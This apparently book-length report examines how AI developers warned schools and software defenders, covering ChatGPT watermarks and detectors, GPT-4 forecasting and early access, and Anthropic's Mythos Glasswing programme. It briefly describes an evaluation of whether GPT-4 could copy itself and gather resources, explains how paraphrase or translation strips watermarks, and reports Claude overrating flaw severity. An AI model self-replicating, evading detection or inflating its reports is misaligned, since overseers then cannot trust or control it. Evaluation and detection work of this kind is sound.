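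Universities could not control their students' computers, so they changed rules and exams. Sciences Po in Paris banned ChatGPT in late January 2023 and warned that students who used it secretly could be expelled. At Stanford, where one student had handed in homework containing the words "As a large language model trained by OpenAI", individual lecturers acted before the university did. Keith Schwarz, who taught computer science, went back to pencil-and-paper exams. A communication course discouraged AI tools but allowed students to use them if they disclosed it.

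A rule against ChatGPT relies partly on students agreeing with it, but even students who agree may break it. *Perception, performance, and detectability of conversational artificial intelligence across 32 university courses* included surveys in five countries. Students in India thought it unethical to use ChatGPT for homework and those in Brazil thought it acceptable, but in both countries 94 per cent planned to use it the following term. Universities that kept their assignments unchanged therefore needed a way to recognise generated text.

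### The watermark OpenAI did not use

OpenAI was working on ways to detect generated text before it released ChatGPT. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson joined the company temporarily in the summer of 2022. In *Should GPT exist?*, he wrote in February 2023 that he had worked since that summer on making generated text detectable, to discourage academic cheating, propaganda and spam. His main contribution was a watermark, a hidden statistical signal in the model's choice of words.

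Normally the server draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Aaronson's method replaces the random draw with one that only looks random. For each candidate token, a secret key and the preceding few tokens determine a number r between 0 and 1. If several tokens are equally likely, the server picks the one with the highest r. In the general case it picks the token with the highest value of

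r^(1/p),

where p is the token's probability. For example, suppose one token has p = 0.7 and r = 0.5, and another has p = 0.3 and r = 0.9. The values are 0.37 and 0.70, so the server picks the second token. Over many draws with different values of r, it would still pick the first 70 per cent of the time. The watermark therefore does not make the writing worse, which Aaronson said many people found counterintuitive.

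Anyone with the key can recalculate r for each token in a suspect essay and add up −ln(1 − r). Each token contributes 1 on average if a person wrote the essay. Watermarked text scores higher because the server favoured tokens with a high r. In watermarked text, a choice between two equally likely tokens contributes 1.5 on average, while a token that was certain to come next contributes 1.

Suppose a quarter of the tokens in a 400-token passage were choices between two equally likely options, and the rest were certain. The expected total would be 450 with the watermark and 400 without it. Totals for human text have a standard deviation of 20, so fewer than one human passage in a hundred would reach 450. With 2,000 tokens, the expected totals would be 2,250 and 2,000, and fewer than one human passage in a million would reach 2,250. Real text offers more varied choices than this example. In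 tests of a prototype, a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal (Aaronson, 2022, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*).

The signal survives if a student changes a few words or moves sentences around, because most of the short sequences stay the same. A student can remove it by having another AI paraphrase the essay, or by asking for the essay in French and putting it through a translation program. OpenAI could instead have stored everything its model wrote and let teachers search the collection, but Aaronson worried that such searches might reveal how other people had used the model.

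Aaronson published the lecture on 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT came out. An OpenAI engineer, Hendrik Kirchner, had already built a prototype of the watermark, and Aaronson hoped OpenAI would include it in future releases. So the method worked by the time of the launch, but OpenAI had not turned it into a tool for teachers or decided whether to do so. In February 2023 it was still weighing the pros and cons.

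OpenAI never deployed the watermark. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk from late 2025, Aaronson said the company feared, among other things, that customers would dislike it and move to a competitor. The Wall Street Journal had reported in August 2024 that nearly 30 per cent of users OpenAI surveyed said they would use ChatGPT less if it added a watermark and a rival did not. OpenAI also worried that watermarking could stigmatise people who used ChatGPT for help writing in a second language. That concern is reasonable, since a watermark shows which program produced the words but not whether the student broke a rule.

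Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025) reported that Google added a similar watermark to its Gemini models and published its method in October 2024. Teachers gained little from it because, according to Aaronson, Google rarely gave people access to the detector. One reason to limit access is that students could otherwise keep editing an essay until it passed. As long as some good chatbots have no watermark, students who want to cheat can use those.

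### Detectors and honest students

Without a watermark, a detector has to classify a text from the writing alone. Edward Tian, a student at Princeton, put one such detector, GPTZero, online in early January 2023. On 31 January OpenAI released a classifier, a language model fine-tuned on pairs of human and machine texts about the same topics. Kirchner and Aaronson were among its developers. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), it correctly labelled 26 per cent of machine-written English texts in a difficult test set as likely AI-written, and mislabelled 9 per cent of human texts the same way. It was very unreliable on passages shorter than 1,000 characters.

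Those rates would have made the classifier harmful as evidence of cheating. If a university received 1,000 essays, 100 of them generated with ChatGPT, the classifier would flag 26 of the generated essays and 81 of the 900 that students wrote themselves. About three out of four flagged students would be innocent, and 74 students who had cheated would go undetected. If only 20 of the essays were generated, it would flag about 5 of them and 88 of the others.

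OpenAI warned people not to use the classifier as their main evidence, and withdrew it on 20 July because of its low accuracy. Some schools had already factored it into their plans. Devin Page, a technology specialist for a Maryland school district, told O'Brien and Gecker in January that districts like his would probably unblock ChatGPT, especially once OpenAI's detection service was in place.

The plagiarism-checking company Turnitin was better prepared than most schools. It had warned teachers about machine writing in May 2020 and, by its own account, had worked on detection for about two years before it launched a detector on 4 April 2023. The detector spread quickly because many universities already sent students' essays through Turnitin. It checked 65 million essays in three months, according to Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns*.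 Universities had little chance to test it first, and some in Britain, including Cambridge, opted out.

Turnitin said its false-positive rate was below 1 per cent for documents in which it found more than a fifth of the text to be AI-written. To keep the rate that low, it accepted that it might miss about 15 per cent of the AI text in a document. At a rate of 1 per cent, the detector would wrongly flag 9 of the 900 honest students in the example, rather than 81. Vanderbilt University had sent Turnitin 75,000 papers in 2022 and calculated that a 1 per cent error rate would have meant about 750 false flags. It switched the detector off in August 2023.

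A student's risk of being falsely flagged also grows over a degree. If every essay has an independent 1 per cent chance of a false flag, a student who submits 40 honest essays has a 33 per cent chance of at least one. In practice the errors are not independent, because some people write more like a machine than others do. Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford reported in 2023 that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 per cent of English-test essays by non-native speakers, but hardly any essays by American eighth-graders. A detector with a low average error rate can therefore still have a high one for foreign students.

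A student also has little evidence with which to contest a detector's flag. A plagiarism checker shows the teacher the suspected source, so the teacher and student can compare it with the essay. Times Higher Education pointed out that generated text has no original to compare. Drafts and a conversation about the essay are better evidence, but they take up the teacher's time.

Detectors have improved since then, though unevenly. A University of California, San Diego course taught in autumn 2025 that "AI classifiers do not quite work" and that watermarking is more reliable (Wang (2025), in *Watermarking GenAI (Part 2)*). But Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago reported in August 2025 that the best commercial detector they tried, Pangram's, produced very few false positives or false negatives on medium and long passages. Other commercial detectors were less accurate, and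 an older open-source one was much worse. A university that rejected detectors in 2023 therefore has reason to reconsider them and test them on its own students' writing, particularly that of second-language speakers. Even a very accurate detector cannot show whether a student used AI to choose a topic, find an argument or plan the essay.

### Whether OpenAI owed schools a warning

Several academics later described ChatGPT's sudden release as a jolt. Klopfer, Reich and colleagues at MIT reported that even educators optimistic about the technology spent the following year scrambling to adapt. OpenAI could have spared them some of this by warning schools beforehand and having guidance or a detector ready at launch.

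The case that OpenAI should have done so rests on what it knew. It had named essay fraud as a misuse of GPT-3 in 2020, and Aaronson was working on a remedy by the summer of 2022. OpenAI was about to make generated essays free and much easier to get, and only it knew when. Altman also argued for this kind of preparation in StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* (2023), saying that the responsible way to introduce AI was gradually, so that institutions could learn early what it could and could not do.

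OpenAI could easily have published a page for educators when it launched ChatGPT on 30 November, explaining that the product wrote passable essays, invented facts and left no reliable trace. It published a preliminary resource on 31 January, 62 days later, after several weeks of preparation in response to the backlash. A fuller guide followed about nine months after the launch, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI Releases Educators' Guide for Teaching With AI* (2023) reported. That guide included classroom examples that OpenAI could hardly have collected before teachers had the product, such as a professor whose graduate students used ChatGPT as a debating partner.

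Teachers would have benefited most from notice before term, so the same amount of notice would have helped them much more in August than in November. Chad Towarnicki, who taught English in Pennsylvania, told a panel that one or two training days could not cover AI, and that teachers were already struggling to keep up once the school year began (Langreo, 2023, *We Need Time to Experiment With AI, Teachers Say*).

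OpenAI can reasonably defend its silence before the launch by saying that it did not expect so many users. Altman called ChatGPT "very much a research release" in his launch announcement, as Willison recalled on its third anniversary, and even the highest staff bets on its popularity were far too low. If those bets had been right, few schools would have noticed ChatGPT, and a letter to every district would have seemed absurd. The defence is weak for the period after the launch, because OpenAI knew within five days how popular ChatGPT was and still took another eight weeks to publish its first guidance.

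GPT-3 had also been public for a year, and Altman thought the step from it to ChatGPT "should have been predictable". Some educators had anticipated AI-written essays. Danny Liu had already used GPT-3 to write most of the University of Sydney's *Assessment and integrity in the age of essay-writing artificial intelligence*, an article warning colleagues about them. But experience with GPT-3 did not fully prepare people for ChatGPT. In a December 2022 post on convincing AI essays, *It has become possible to use cutting-edge AI language models to generate...*, Koplin and Hatherley wrote that ChatGPT lacked some of the limitations they had expected from using earlier models. They would probably have given a high grade to its answer on luck egalitarianism, a theory of fairness, and how it might apply to research on slowing ageing.

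Schools might not have believed a warning anyway. Few had acted on the evidence about GPT-3, and Howard's experience with GPT-2 suggested that people needed to see a model's writing first. This is an argument for giving some educators access to the model as part of the warning. OpenAI was already testing the chatbot privately, and could have asked a few teachers and examiners to give it their own assignments and mark the results. Those marked essays would have persuaded other schools more than anything OpenAI wrote.

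Aaronson answered a broader complaint, that AI companies had no right to release language models on an "unsuspecting world". He asked who had given earlier inventors the right to release the printing press, cars or the internet. That is a reasonable answer to people who think OpenAI needed permission. Asking for a warning is a much smaller demand, since OpenAI could have given one and still released the product.

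The hardest practical problem was time, because after its ten-day sprint OpenAI could not have given schools a month's notice of ChatGPT without delaying the release. With ten days' notice, a lecturer could have moved a December take-home exam into a supervised room, but an examination board could have changed very little. The board needed to know how well models would soon write more than it needed a product's name or launch date, and OpenAI already had a good idea of that from GPT-4.

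## GPT-4 in 2023: predicted scores and early access for selected educators

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and reached the public on 14 March 2023. OpenAI therefore had about seven months to prepare for its release, whereas it had prepared the launch of ChatGPT in ten days. During those months, its staff could try GPT-4 on any essay question or exam paper. Even before training finished, they had predicted some of its scores from much smaller models.

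### Predicting a model from smaller ones

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss, the average penalty for its predictions, to the resources used to train it. OpenAI used the form

L(C) = aC^b + c,

where C is the computing power, L(C) is the loss, and a, b and c are numbers fitted to training runs that have already finished. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as C grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much computing power the developer used, since nobody can predict text perfectly.

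Suppose a developer trains three small models with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power and measures losses of 3.00, 2.60 and 2.28. The loss fell by 0.40 and then by 0.32, so the second tenfold increase brought 80 per cent of the improvement of the first. If that pattern continues, four more tenfold increases will lower the loss by 0.256, 0.205, 0.164 and 0.131. The developer can therefore expect a loss of about 1.52 from a model trained with a million units, before paying for it. (The fitted values are a = 2, b = −0.097 and c = 1.)

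According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted GPT-4's final loss on its own code, which was not in the training text, from smaller models that used no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the training run began, and it was very accurate. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, estimated that all the small models together used about 0.1 per cent of the resources GPT-4 needed.

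Such a forecast helps a developer decide whether to pay for a large training run, but it would not help a teacher, because nobody can work out from a loss of 1.52 whether the model will pass a history exam. That loss means the model is in effect choosing between 4.6 equally likely tokens.

OpenAI therefore also predicted a practical skill. HumanEval is a set of programming problems in which the model writes a short Python function and a program checks whether it works. The pass rate is the share of attempts that work. OpenAI found that, approximately,

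−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k),

where E is the average over the problems, and α and k are positive constants. If k were 0.1, for example, a thousand times as much computing power would halve the left-hand side. A model that solved a problem in 10 per cent of attempts would then have a successor that solved it in about 32 per cent.

OpenAI recorded its HumanEval predictions before GPT-4's training ended, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were close for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

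This method extrapolates from small models' pass rates, so it works only on problems that small models already solve occasionally. It cannot predict an ability that only a much larger model has. Trends can also reverse. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, models judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, whatever its outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse on this task, but GPT-4 did better.

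OpenAI reported no advance predictions for exams or essays. It published its predictions for loss and HumanEval in March 2023, alongside the results, so outsiders had no advance notice. It planned to register predictions for more abilities before training future models and hoped that other developers would do the same.

### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* had already described this combination of predictable loss and unpredictable abilities in 2022, comparing it to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a particular day. For example, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, where guessing would score 25 per cent. The full model, with 280 billion parameters, scored 60 per cent. Some Google models that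 write programs improved very little over a hundredfold increase in size, but doubling the size once more, from 68 to 138 billion parameters, raised the share of their programs that worked from 6 to 13 per cent.

Bowman compares training a larger model to buying a "mystery box". The developer can be confident that the model will have some valuable new abilities, but cannot be sure which ones. It may not find them all when it tests the finished model, either. OpenAI had made GPT-3 widely available several months before researchers discovered that the model solved hard problems better when asked to write out its reasoning.

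In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford University argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose a ten-digit answer to a sum counts as correct only if every digit is right. Steady improvement on individual digits can then look like a sudden jump in the score. If a model gets each digit right 60 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get the whole answer right 0.6 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent per digit that rises to 11 per cent, and at 95 per cent per digit to 60 per cent.

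Another reason multiple-choice scores are hard to predict is that they depend on the probability a model gives to the wrong options, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). A larger model may give the right option a higher probability, say 30 per cent instead of 20, but it still gets the question wrong if the probability of one wrong option has risen to 35 per cent.

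This objection matters for developers, who can often see an ability coming if they measure something finer than right or wrong answers, as OpenAI did when it averaged the logarithms of pass rates. This suggests that developers could give earlier warnings. But a pupil needs the whole answer, so a model that goes from 0.6 to 60 per cent correct still becomes useful in schools very suddenly.

### How forecasts have turned out since

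Later research has had mixed success in predicting test scores. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published data and found that scores closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39 per cent of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. Prediction works better under controlled conditions, according to research cited in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). However, further training after the main run can make models that used similar amounts of computing power perform very differently.

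*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaced the fixed formula with a small neural network that predicts a model's future accuracy from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the average error was 1.99 per cent, compared with 3.56 per cent for a standard formula. This is an improvement for anyone who already has a test and a series of earlier scores, but it would not have helped predict an ability that nobody had thought to measure.

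Developers rarely publish the loss of their leading models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026 and proposed that developers use loss as a shared measure of progress. On OpenAI's current test set, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). That small difference accompanied a rise from about the 10th percentile for GPT-3.5 to about the 90th for GPT-4 on a simulated American bar exam, by OpenAI's estimate.

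Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Anyone extending the earlier trend would have expected one year of the recent progress to take seven years. OpenAI avoided this problem in its prediction for GPT-4 by using small models trained with the same methods. Outsiders usually do not know when a developer has changed its methods.

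Loss also leaves out whatever a model gains from later reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised this objection to Pachocki's proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reported his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks models' progress, found that overall progress sped up at roughly the time developers turned to reinforcement learning. A developer forecasting its next model today therefore has to predict the effects of both pretraining and reinforcement learning, whereas GPT-4's exam results came mainly from pretraining.

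Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI models' test scores. In summer 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest in which experienced forecasters, with access to experts and a cash incentive, predicted the best scores on two tests for each of the next four years. After one year, the scores had passed the consensus forecast for 2024, according to Bowman, and in early 2023 GPT-4 passed the forecast for 2025 on the one test for which OpenAI had reported a result. On MATH, a set of competition maths problems, the best score in 2022 was 50.3 per cent, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes as in the far tail of what forecasters had thought possible.

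*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that by the contest's second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had become more realistic, while those of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in general forecasting contests, were still too low. This record is short, covers only a few tests, and concerns scores rather than consequences. On consequences, OpenAI had made the opposite mistake in 2019, when it expected GPT-2 to be misused sooner than it was. A school that had relied on the 2021 forecasts would have prepared for much weaker models than its pupils were soon using.

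### Who had GPT-4 before the public

| Group | First use of GPT-4 | Lead time before 14 March 2023 | Use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff | August 2022 | About seven months | Testing, fine-tuning and safeguards |
| Outside experts | August 2022 onwards | Up to seven months | Looking for dangerous or biased behaviour |
| Khan Academy | August or September 2022 | Six to seven months | Building a tutor |
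| Most schools | 14 March 2023 or later | None | None available |

OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts in fields including chemistry, computer security, law and education to test the model, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*. OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of testers favoured people from universities, the technology industry and English-speaking Western countries. The card describes the risks OpenAI found and its response to them. It lists twelve kinds of risk, but academic cheating is not among them. The closest is overreliance, which includes the possibility that depending on the model might stop people from learning new skills.

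Some testers had earlier versions of GPT-4 than the one the public would get. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and acquire resources without help. It concluded that the versions it tried could not do so effectively, but OpenAI had not given it the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. Early access can therefore lead people to underestimate the released model. An examiner with the August version would have had to allow for some improvement by March.

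Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free online lessons, had GPT-4 at least eleven weeks before ChatGPT came out. Its founder, Sal Khan, received access in August 2022 and was under a non-disclosure agreement for six months, according to *AI & GPT-4 Revolutionize Education With Sal Khan* (2023), a summary of a podcast interview. Piedmont Exedra's *AI in school* (2023) reported that Khan had been working with OpenAI for six months by GPT-4's launch, which suggests a start in mid-September 2022.

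Khan and his colleagues realised during their first weekend with the model that people could cheat with it, he told a conference in December 2023 (Fortune, 2023). Khan Academy spent the following months building Khanmigo, a tutor meant to help pupils work out an answer instead of giving it to them. Its staff wrote more than 100 examples of how the tutor and a pupil should talk to each other (Khan Academy's *Top AI-in-Education Moments of 2023*). They also added safeguards against cheating and features for teachers.

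Early versions of GPT-4 made mistakes in mathematics, which a tutor should not do often. Gizmodo's *Khan Academy Head Wants AI to Assist Kids* reports that Khan Academy's staff looked for workarounds and told OpenAI, whose developers found and fixed badly labelled mathematics in the training data. Khanmigo also works through a problem privately before it replies, which Khan said made its mathematics three to four times more accurate.

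Khanmigo opened on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI launched GPT-4, as THE Journal's *Khan Academy Pilots GPT-4 Powered Tool Khanmigo for Teachers* (2023) reported. Khanmigo was a limited pilot with a public waiting list. OpenAI's *Khan Academy*, a page published for the launch, explains that early participants would watch for and report errors, especially in mathematics. Khan Academy had built a usable product in six months, which was too little time to show that pupils learned more with it.

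Most schools had no comparable notice. When New York City confirmed its block on ChatGPT in January 2023, Khan Academy had been working with GPT-4, a stronger model, for more than three months. By the time GPT-4 was released in March, schools had had 104 days to try ChatGPT, so the new model was less of a shock than it would otherwise have been. But they could not test their assignments on it in advance, and the people in education who had done so had agreed to keep quiet. Khan Academy could have repeated the general warnings about GPT-3 without breaking its agreement, but it could not have shown teachers what GPT-4 wrote.

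The partnership weakens the defence that OpenAI didn't warn schools because it had no time. OpenAI had time with GPT-4, and it trusted an outside organisation to keep the model confidential. It could have offered the same terms to an examination board or a large school district. Either could then have marked GPT-4's answers to its own assignments and had new rules ready for the day of release, even if it could not explain them beforehand. OpenAI probably chose Khan Academy partly because a partner with a finished product makes a good launch announcement.

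### Forecasting the effect of the launch

OpenAI also tried to predict how releasing GPT-4 would affect other developers. It worried about "acceleration risk", its term for the risk that a race between companies would lower safety standards, spread bad practices and speed up the development of more powerful systems. It recruited forecasters with good records in competitions and asked them how changing the launch's timing, publicity and commercial terms would affect measurable signs of such a race.

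The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, as would quieter publicity than GPT-3's. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety research and testing, partly because of this concern, but it released GPT-4 in March without waiting another six. Several partners announced products the same day. OpenAI said it had learned from "recent deployments" that quiet publicity had limited effect when a new ability was easy for people to use. Those deployments presumably included ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched as a modest research preview.

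OpenAI described the forecasting method as experimental and did not publish the size of the predicted effects, so outsiders cannot judge whether it dismissed a strong warning or a weak one. Later events also do not show whether waiting would have slowed competitors further. They took some time to catch up with GPT-4, which led Epoch AI's index of model capabilities for roughly a year, while no later model has led for much more than three months. ChatGPT had also already given them a reason to hurry.

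Releasing GPT-4 six months later would have given schools more time to prepare only if OpenAI had told them about the model in the meantime. But telling thousands of schools would also have alerted OpenAI's competitors. Giving a few examiners confidential access would have revealed much less, which is another reason to think it was OpenAI's best option.

### Exam scores as notice to examiners

On launch day, OpenAI published GPT-4's scores on several dozen academic and professional exams, alongside GPT-3.5's. These included AP exams, which American pupils take for university credit and which are marked from 1 to 5.

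| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 213 out of 400 | 298 out of 400 |
| LSAT (law school entrance) | 149 | 163 |
| AP Calculus BC | 1 | 4 |
| AP Chemistry | 2 | 4 |
| AP US History | 4 | 5 |
| AP English Literature | 2 | 2 |
| GRE Writing (graduate school entrance) | 4 out of 6 | 4 out of 6 |

These results were much easier for educators to use than a loss or a HumanEval score. Examiners know what a 4 in calculus means, and they could see which subjects' scores had changed most. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on both written and multiple-choice questions and had not trained it specifically for the exams. GPT-4's training data included a minority of the questions, so OpenAI also scored each exam without them and reported the lower of the two results.

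GPT-4's best-known result was its bar exam score, which OpenAI put at about the 90th percentile, probably too high. In 2024 Eric Martínez, a researcher at MIT, pointed out that this estimate relied on February sittings, which include many people who have already failed. Compared with people who sat the exam in July, GPT-4 was below the 69th percentile overall and at about the 48th on the essays.

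A more serious limitation for examiners was that OpenAI published no marks for coursework or take-home essays, the assessments at risk. It had tested GPT-4 on the bar exam and AP exams, which candidates sit under supervision and without access to a chatbot. GPT-4's score of 2 in AP English Literature might even have reassured an English teacher, although a weaker model had already written physics essays that averaged a first-class mark at Durham.

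OpenAI also published the scores too late to give advance notice of GPT-4, because anyone who paid for ChatGPT's subscription could use the model that same day. OpenAI could have measured most of the scores months earlier. On multiple-choice questions, the base model did as well on average as the fine-tuned one, so GPT-4 already had much of its exam ability when the main training ended in August 2022.

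Examiners could still use the table to prepare for later models. GPT-3.5 got the lowest possible mark in calculus and GPT-4 got the second highest, so GPT-4's low mark in literature was a poor reason to leave literature coursework unchanged. An examination board planning a two-year course in March 2023 was setting work for pupils to hand in during 2025, when they would be using GPT-4's successors.

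## Claude Mythos Preview in 2026: early access for those who defend software

OpenAI gave one educational organisation early access to GPT-4 under a promise of secrecy. In April 2026 Anthropic tried early access openly and on a larger scale with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model unusually good at finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. Anthropic offered it first to about 50 organisations that make or maintain important software, so they could repair their code before attackers had a comparable model. Early access had a better chance of working with software than in education because software makers can patch a flaw.

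### From the leak to a public version

Anthropic's staff could use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. Outsiders learned of the model on 26 March, when *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had accidentally left nearly 3,000 unpublished files publicly searchable because its publishing software made uploads public by default. One file was a draft announcement in which Anthropic called the model "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and planned to give defenders a head start. Anthropic blamed human error, closed public access to the files and confirmed that a few customers were already testing the model.

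The leak gave the public 12 days' notice of the announcement, but few readers could do much with it. A hospital's IT staff, for example, could learn that better attacks were coming, but not which of their programs were at risk. They could still install patches faster and tighten access to their systems. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave much the same advice after the announcement, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

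Anthropic announced the model on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026), named after its new programme for defenders. It also published a system card, as OpenAI had for GPT-4. The card ran to 244 pages, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, and was Anthropic's first for a model it was not making generally available. In the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic said it was withholding the model mainly because of its skill at cyberattacks, and that the company's safety policy had not required this. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, contrasted this specific danger with the vaguer fear that had led OpenAI to withhold GPT-2.

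Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the programme on 2 June. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are programs that check for dangerous requests and answers. According to AWS (2026), customers who already had Mythos Preview could use Claude Mythos 5, the same model without those classifiers. The safeguards were meant to stop ordinary users from attacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

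The public release came sooner than Anthropic's statements had suggested. A week earlier, Anthropic had written in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for general access and knew of no other developer that had. It may have finished its safeguards that week or settled for a lower standard. The American government soon ordered it to suspend access to both models.

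### Who received the model, and on what terms

Project Glasswing began with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anyone may read and reuse open-source code, and volunteers often maintain it. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could scan their own code and the open-source code they relied on.

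For the June expansion, Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members came from more than 15 countries, and many worked in power, water, healthcare and communications, sectors largely missing from the first group. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving the model.

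Anthropic allowed partners to use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity. It monitored them for misuse but did not block suspicious requests, since defenders also need to write attacks to check whether a flaw is dangerous. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its choice of partners to prevent misuse.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for the model. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source organisations, with $2.5 million going to two security projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Credits pay for more scanning, but volunteer maintainers also need time to deal with the reports. In August Anthropic added a $35 million fund, again in credits, to help maintainers patch flaws and automate the work (*Bringing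 the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*).

### From a suspected flaw to a patch

Partners that found flaws in their own products could fix them directly. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and had to report the flaws it found to their maintainers. It usually followed coordinated vulnerability disclosure, and one of six outside security firms did much of the checking. The firm reproduced the problem, judged how serious it was and wrote a report for the maintainer. Anthropic sent other findings straight to maintainers without this check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them.

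Under the policy then in force, Anthropic would publish a flaw 90 days after reporting it, or about 45 days after a patch if that came first. Until then, it listed only a hash of each finding, which is a code computed from the finding's details. The hash does not reveal the flaw, but anyone who later reads the details can recompute the hash to check that Anthropic has not altered them. Unlike Project Zero's early notices, these listings did not name the affected project, so its users could not plan for the patch.

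After about a month, partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to a progress report of 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic did not give the total number the partners had fixed. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model.

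Anthropic published the number of patches for open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the counts of reports and patches for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated these counts.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by a model | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
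| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The November count includes flaws found with other Claude models. Between the two dates, Anthropic sent out about 21 reports a day and maintainers patched about 3, so the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458, even though the share that maintainers had patched doubled. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws.

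In May, Anthropic gave three explanations: most reports were still within their 90-day window, some maintainers issued patches without announcing them, and many maintainers were overloaded. The first explanation had become much weaker by November. The evidence for overload is strong, because several maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. They were already receiving many poor AI-generated reports from other people, and a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Companies patched their own code faster. In three weeks, business customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

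Checking was also slow. By November the security firms had reviewed 6,376 suspected flaws and confirmed 6,009 (94 per cent), but maintainers had received reports on only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws. More than 4,000 had not been passed on, though other people had already reported some of them. Maintainers had also received 3,225 reports directly, without independent review, so they had to check for themselves whether the flaw was real in more than three in five of the reports they received.

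Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reviewed Anthropic's public records about five months into the project. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but its detailed list showed only 202. Some of the mismatch may be due to late updates, since Anthropic had updated the list only twice. Anthropic had also withdrawn 245 findings, more than the list showed as patched, and 18 flaws already had patches before Anthropic reported them. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but the figures come from Anthropic's records.

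Claude also seems to have overrated the severity of the flaws. Among those that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent. Anthropic's own May figures show a similar gap. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated high or critical, and agreed with that rating for 1,094, or 62 per cent. The other 38 per cent were minor or not real. The partners' figure of 10,000 may be too high by a similar proportion, since Anthropic did not explain who had rated those flaws.

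### How long the head start lasted

The organisations that received the model early got very different amounts of time before Fable 5.

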